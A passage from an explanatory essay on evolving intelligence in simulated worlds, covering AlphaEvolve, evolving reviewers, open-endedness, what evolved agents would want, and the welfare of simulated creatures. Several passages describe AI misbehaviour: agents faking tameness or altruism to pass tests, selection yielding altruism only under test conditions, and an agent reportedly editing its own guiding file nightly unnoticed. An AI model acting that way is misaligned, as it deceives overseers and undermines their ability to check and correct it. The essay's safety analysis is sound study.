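and breaks even at 80% accuracy. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, mistakes cost nothing but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent had to answer in under 100 tokens to make a profit. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to short answers also left the model no room to work through the sums. The agents knew nothing of the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been adjusting their behaviour to suit the market.

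The team also ran a version in which agents died and reproduced at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this may be chance, but rewriting a prompt may also tend to make it more elaborate, and so more accurate, without any selection. Without this control, the team could have credited selection with the whole rise to 94%.

Selection in the first market produced a better way to use an ability the model already had. Selection on prompts may not be able to do more than that, which would limit how far a population of identical models can evolve.

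### Evolution without a world

Another approach keeps variation and selection but drops the creatures, the food and the landscape. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator that the user usually provides scores the results. The evaluator is a fitness function, and the language model replaces random mutation, as one did in the Core War experiment.

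In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4-by-4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve has since produced results outside mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in tests on planning the flow of power through electricity grids, the system raised the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

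Somebody has to write the evaluator, though, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions. Avida's designers avoided this difficulty because they already knew the steps to EQU.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the code around a language model, such as its instructions and tools, and lets part of the evaluator evolve. In the programming experiments, each member of the population contains a coder, a reviewer and an agent that edits the code of both. A coder's score depends partly on whether its programs pass a benchmark's tests and partly on the current reviewer's verdicts.

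The reviewer stays the same for a while so that scores are comparable. At set points, a new reviewer replaces it if the new one does better on a fixed set of code changes already known to be good or bad. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. Later reviewers also earn credit for rejecting work that an earlier one accepted, which makes it harder for coders to benefit from a lenient reviewer.

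Iacob and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks. At the model's low reasoning setting, the best evolved coder solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had never used. A comparable search with a fixed evaluator produced a coder that solved 75.0% and stopped finding better ones partway through its run. Progress in POET also lasted longer with a wider range of obstacle courses. The open-endedness is still limited, because every reviewer has to agree with the same fixed collection of judgements.

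### Has direct training made the world unnecessary?

The DeepSWE results also support the main objection to evolving intelligence in a simulated world. Without evolved code, GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8% of the tasks at its low reasoning setting and 83.0% at its high one. Evolved code raised the high-setting score only to 85.7%. Nearly all of the ability came from training, and no agent from PolyWorld or the Harvard worlds could attempt any of the tasks. If the goal is a machine that can do human intellectual work, it seems unreasonable to start again from creatures as simple as worms.

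The blogger nostalgebraist made a more general version of this objection in response to Kokotajlo's essay. He argued that people who imagine a technology often ask how much computation it would take, but should also ask what else that computation could do, because the technology may not be a sensible use of it. The computation needed for Crystal Nights would also cover about 200 million training runs the size of Grok 4's, so anyone who had that much would have to believe that simulating a planet was the best use of it.

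nostalgebraist also complained that the essay's examples describe the computation going in and leave readers to assume that something impressive will come out. This seems right about Crystal Nights. Developers of language models can measure how performance improves as they add computation, and nobody has a comparable curve for evolved creatures. Kokotajlo accepted that the essay could have argued more for its conclusions, and later lowered the 90% estimate for the five projects together to 80%. But Kokotajlo also pointed out that Crystal Nights would be unaffected if larger language models stopped improving. That makes it a kind of insurance, though by late 2026 nobody has needed to claim on it.

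Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a reason to think that training on human data will not be enough. Going beyond what humans know requires a system that keeps making discoveries, and they define such a system from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what it will produce next. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item that appears at time *T*, after seeing everything up to time *t*. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

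- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later time *T′* at which *L*(*t*, *T′*) > *L*(*t*, *T*), so something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: if *t′* is later than *t* but before *T*, then *L*(*t′*, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*), so seeing more of the past always helps.

A television showing static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns that it is random noise and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

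Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset fails the novelty condition, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually stop being surprised. TerraLingua's manifestos might fail it for the same reason if the observer had read enough human manifestos. Other systems may meet the condition only for a time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variations in a successor to DeepMind's XLand, stopped producing much novelty after about a month because its tasks and its network were both limited.

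In 2024 Hughes and colleagues expected that scaling alone would soon stop bringing much improvement in models trained on human data. The leading models of 2026 don't really test that prediction, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on their own attempts at problems. Hughes and colleagues had listed reinforcement learning as one of four routes to open-endedness, along with self-improvement, programs that generate new tasks, and evolution guided by language models. None of the four requires a population of creatures that eat and breed. Their argument is therefore a good reason to build systems that learn from more than human text, but it supports building something like AlphaEvolve at least as much as it supports building a simulated planet.

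The Harvard team has a different answer because it wants to understand how intelligence arises. Language models are poor subjects for that, however good they become, because they learned from people who were already intelligent. TerraLingua's agents, for example, often gave each other energy and rarely fought, and the team links this to the cooperative habits that developers train into such models. If creatures that started with no such habits evolved to share food, that would be evidence about how cooperation begins, even if none of them could ever write code.

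## Could the evolved agents be used, and would it be right to run the world?

Intelligent agents that evolved in a simulated world could probably learn to understand ours, but they would start with no human language or knowledge. Their goals would come from whatever had helped their ancestors reproduce, and nobody knows how to choose those goals without interfering with the evolution that should produce the intelligence. Running the world might also cause suffering on an enormous scale. Designers could probably prevent some of it, but hunger and danger are part of what makes intelligence useful to a creature.

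### Would the agents understand our world?

If Crystal Nights succeeded, its cleverest creatures would know how things fall, burn and break in their own world, but perhaps little else. That world might work quite differently from ours. Humans had brains much like today's for over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, points out that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, but more probably a farmer.

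Clune does not expect this to matter for long, because a truly general intelligence would need little experience to learn something new. Programmers could connect it to a robot and let it learn about our world. It could presumably learn to communicate with people too, however alien its mind. This is plausible if the creatures are that general. But evolution would have tested them only on problems in their own world, so they could be clever, as octopuses are, and still be unable to learn a human language.

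The designers could also start teaching the agents early. Kokotajlo suggests in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that some of the food-dispensing monoliths could teach English. Clune would let the program that generates the environments use the internet, so that agents could practise on real photographs, videos of people demonstrating skills and problems from textbooks. Another remedy is to make the simulated physics as realistic as possible, so that what the agents learn remains true outside the simulation.

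A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay who works in aerospace doubted that simulated physics could be realistic enough. Engineers have too few good measurements for many problems, such as how propellant sloshes in weightlessness, and a faster computer cannot supply more. Kokotajlo replied that the physics does not have to be accurate, only complex enough in the right ways. The commenter accepted this, since people play video games well even when the physics is nothing like ours.

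That addresses whether intelligence could evolve, but not what the agents would know. An excellent engineer from a world with simplified physics would have to relearn much of engineering, some of it through slow trial and error with real materials. Practice in varied simulations can shorten this relearning. Another commenter gives the example of Dactyl, an OpenAI robot hand that learned to adapt to new conditions by training in simulations with randomly varied settings.

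*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests a way to study the problem with few resources. Researchers could train agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. For instance, they could change a few physical constants for POET's walkers and see which ones still reach the end of the course.

### What would the agents want?

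Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what experimenters hope for, what their program rewards and what the agents pursue. The experimenters might hope for a helpful general intelligence. A simulated planet rewards surviving and reproducing. The agents would pursue whatever their brains had evolved to want. Humans evolved to want food and sex, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But people still want sex when they use birth control to avoid having children, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

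A world that rewards survival does not reward helpfulness, whereas someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. Clune worries that a violent, competitive world would produce agents with human vices such as hatred, jealousy and deception, because those traits had helped their ancestors win. Such a world might also produce intelligence sooner, which would tempt some organisations to build one despite the risk.

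Ecoffet and colleagues see a hopeful side to this. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded, and that a society organised purely to maximise reproduction would have little room for love, justice or creativity. A gap between what a program rewards and what its agents want could therefore be a good thing, although AI safety researchers usually try to close it. They also mention moral realism, the disputed view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, intelligent agents might reason their way to the same morality as people. But the gap allows dangerous goals as much as good ones, and an agent that worked out what is right might still not do it.

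Designers therefore face what Ecoffet and colleagues call a tension between control and creativity. The researchers imagine two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, but may discover new weapons along the way. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on, and progress may be very slow.

The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, so animals can respond quickly to deliberate shaping. But the cane toads released in Australia did not solve the problem they were meant to solve, and they badly damaged the local ecology. The makers of a simulated planet could at least pause it and try again. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest splitting a run into several copies with different random events to see how much outcomes vary.

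Tameness is also a modest goal, because a tame fox tolerates people but does not share their aims. A creature intelligent enough to understand the breeding programme could act tame to survive it. Researchers might detect the pretence by studying its brain, but current methods suit particular kinds of neural network, and evolution could produce a kind that nobody has seen before. Neuroscientists have not reverse-engineered even the human brain.

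More recent work asks how long a safety check remains valid. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from the definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed, in which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict. They write the expected harm from a future product *A* as

*R* = *E*[*h*(*A*) | *M*]

*h*(*A*) is the harm that *A* would do, and *M* is what an observer has learned from everything the system has produced so far. A product passes the check if *R* is below some limit. A later product may still exceed the limit, and the more novel it is, the less we can infer about it from the earlier check. An agent can also change after it has passed. For example, an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file guiding its behaviour, and nobody noticed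 for two weeks.

Outdated checks would be a problem in a world where each generation differs from the last, but novelty alone does not make a system dangerous. A program that composed increasingly strange music would be unpredictable but harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that bad values do not follow from their definition of open-endedness alone. They also argue that no designer can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. One example is OpenClaw's public library of add-on skills, which reportedly grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of the agent's launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

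Their proposed remedies include limiting how much each product may differ from the one before, and having overseers that evolve along with the system. A simpler precaution for a simulated planet would be to stop evolution before using any of the agents, so that people use the same agents they have tested, though agents that learn could still change afterwards.

### Could a closed world select for altruism?

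Cannell is more optimistic and thinks a simulated world is the safest place to find out how powerful agents would behave. He proposes raising small societies of agents in closed worlds, or "simboxes", where nobody has heard of computers and magic takes the place of advanced technology. Human judges would watch the agents, inspect their thoughts and score their altruism. In one version of the final test, the most successful agent gains great magical power and must either rule the world for ever, with everyone else dead, or give up its own life to resurrect the others and give them lasting power. The designers would keep the kinds of mind that make the altruistic choice.

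An agent that does not know it is being tested has no reason to fake good behaviour for the judges, but Cannell admits that agents may come to suspect a test. An agent that believes in a god who rewards kindness also has a selfish reason to be kind, and human societies have repeatedly invented such religions. Cannell would therefore have writers give the agents belief systems without divine judgement, or with gods who judge something other than altruism, though the agents might not keep to these beliefs.

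Timing is another difficulty. Cannell's agents would begin with a selfish drive to control their surroundings, because this helps them learn, and would come to care about others as they matured. Agents that changed too early might not learn enough to understand other agents, while those that changed too late could be powerful and still selfish.

Selection could also undermine the test. The agents never see the judges' scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges, but the project uses those scores to decide which designs to keep. After many rounds, some of the remaining designs could produce altruism only under test conditions. An agent's choice in a world of magic may also poorly predict what it would do after learning that strangers had staged its whole life as an experiment.

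Cannell proposes that engineers design these minds, with learning systems modelled on the brain and a mechanism that makes them value what others want. A footnote rules out evolving them blindly. The proposal is therefore a better argument for testing designed minds in simulated worlds than for letting minds evolve there.

### How much suffering might it take?

In Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), the short story that gave Kokotajlo's scenario its name, the billionaire Daniel Cliff owns an extraordinarily fast processor and tries to hire Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher, to evolve conscious AI on it. She refuses, telling him that evolution "is about failure and death". Cliff asks whether she isn't grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors went through. She answers that nobody inflicted their suffering deliberately, and that humans could not have come to exist any other way.

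Cliff goes ahead without her. His creatures, crab-like animals called Phites, become at least as intelligent as chimpanzees but do not develop language. He and his chief engineer therefore start famines and provide new foods that only a cleverer creature could get. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but the engineer warns that this would greatly reduce the chance of success, and Cliff tells himself that the suffering is shallow.

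Then the Phites begin to talk, and Cliff discovers that they talk about grief. He abolishes death that night, but he has to stop births too, because his hardware has no room for more Phites. They keep trying to have children and cannot understand why they fail. Eventually they escape into a universe they created and take the hardware with them.

A story is not evidence of what would happen, but Dehghani's argument is serious. It is stronger now than in 2008 because language models are another way to build capable AI, which makes the suffering much harder to defend as necessary. Clune asked in 2019 whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering and concentrate on ones that do not.

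Cotra's estimate of the computation is based on 10²¹ worm-like animals over 10¹⁶ seconds, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁹ years of life. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that such a worm feels anything, and a year of its experience mattered a millionth as much as a year of a person's, the expected total would be equivalent to 3 × 10¹⁷ human years. That is over 40,000 times the experience of everyone who has ever lived, if 100 billion people lived for 70 years each.

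These weights are invented, the total includes good experiences as well as bad ones, and many people distrust arguments that multiply tiny chances by huge numbers. But anyone who ignores the worms completely has to be extremely confident that they feel nothing. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that people should accept that a very wide range of beings may matter morally, and give at least some consideration to quintillions of them, including invertebrates and some AIs.

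Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. Being artificial is therefore not enough to make simulated creatures matter less. They also argue that creating such a being would add to our duties to it, much as parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers, so the creatures could have a right to complain even though they owe their lives to the experimenters.

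Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend this argument to artificial life. They point out that committees already regulate how researchers treat vertebrates, and that the United Kingdom has extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. A similar committee could review plans for simulated worlds.

Cliff also promises that his creatures will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because he can select for those traits. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially concerned about the temptation to create human-level AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its makers. Breeding agents to be devoted to people might make them safer to use, but it could also wrong them.

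### Could designers remove death and pain?

People usually defend such projects by saying that the early agents are too simple to feel anything. This is reasonable for worlds like PolyWorld and the Harvard team's, where the agents have very simple brains. But the defence gets weaker as a project succeeds in evolving intelligence, and no test could show the experimenters when to stop relying on it. If they waited until the agents had language, as Cliff did, they might starve creatures as clever as chimpanzees.

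Starting with advanced animals would save computation but make this problem worse. Simulating 100,000 ape-like animals for 6 million years would involve only 6 × 10¹¹ years of animal life, a tiny fraction of the total for worms, but hardly anyone doubts that real apes can suffer.

Natural selection needs some creatures to leave more descendants than others, which can happen without any of them dying. A computer with limited memory has to make room for the descendants, but the program could do this by painlessly removing creatures too old to breed or by storing them on disk. In Chromaria, no creature starved or fought, and new kinds still evolved, though none became intelligent.

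Cannell suggests archiving every agent of moral worth so that people can revive it later, and estimates that storing a human-like mind would cost about $100 a year. That is cheap for a few thousand minds but not for a whole planet of agents. At the same price per byte, storing one kilobyte for each of 10²¹ worms would cost $10 trillion a year, and this would cover only the worms alive at one moment.

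Kokotajlo's idea of letting creatures come back to life would weaken selection. Suppose careful creatures have a 90% chance of surviving long enough to breed and careless ones have a 60% chance, so the careful ones leave 1.5 times as many offspring. If every creature gets a second life, the chances rise to 99% and 84%, and careful creatures leave only 1.18 times as many. With a third life the ratio falls to 1.07, and genes for carefulness would take about six times as many generations to spread as without revival. But creatures that remembered dying could learn from it, which might reward intelligence in a way that permanent death cannot.

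Pain would be harder to remove. Without some signal that a thing is bad for them, creatures could not learn from mistakes they survive and would have to rely on inherited reflexes. Cannell thinks designers might avoid or fake some suffering, because human pain seems to go beyond what such a signal requires. It can drive people to suicide, which an agent that wanted only more control over its future would never choose. But any agent with preferences will sometimes be in a state it wants to leave, and nobody knows which of those states would feel bad.

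Pain could evolve even if the designers left it out of the first creatures. If brains can evolve freely and pain helps a creature survive, selection will favour mutations that produce it. To prevent this, the designers would have to recognise pain in an unfamiliar kind of brain and restrict the genome so that pain could not evolve. That restriction might also rule out useful abilities.

Much of the pressure to become cleverer comes from hunger. A well-fed creature has little reason to try an unfamiliar fruit, and a creature that dies quickly has little time to try one. The designers could feed every creature and let those that solved puzzles have more offspring. Selection would then favour intelligence without starvation, provided the creatures had some other motive to try the puzzles. But the designers would have to decide which achievements to reward with offspring, which would bring back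 the fitness function that natural selection in the simulated world was meant to avoid.
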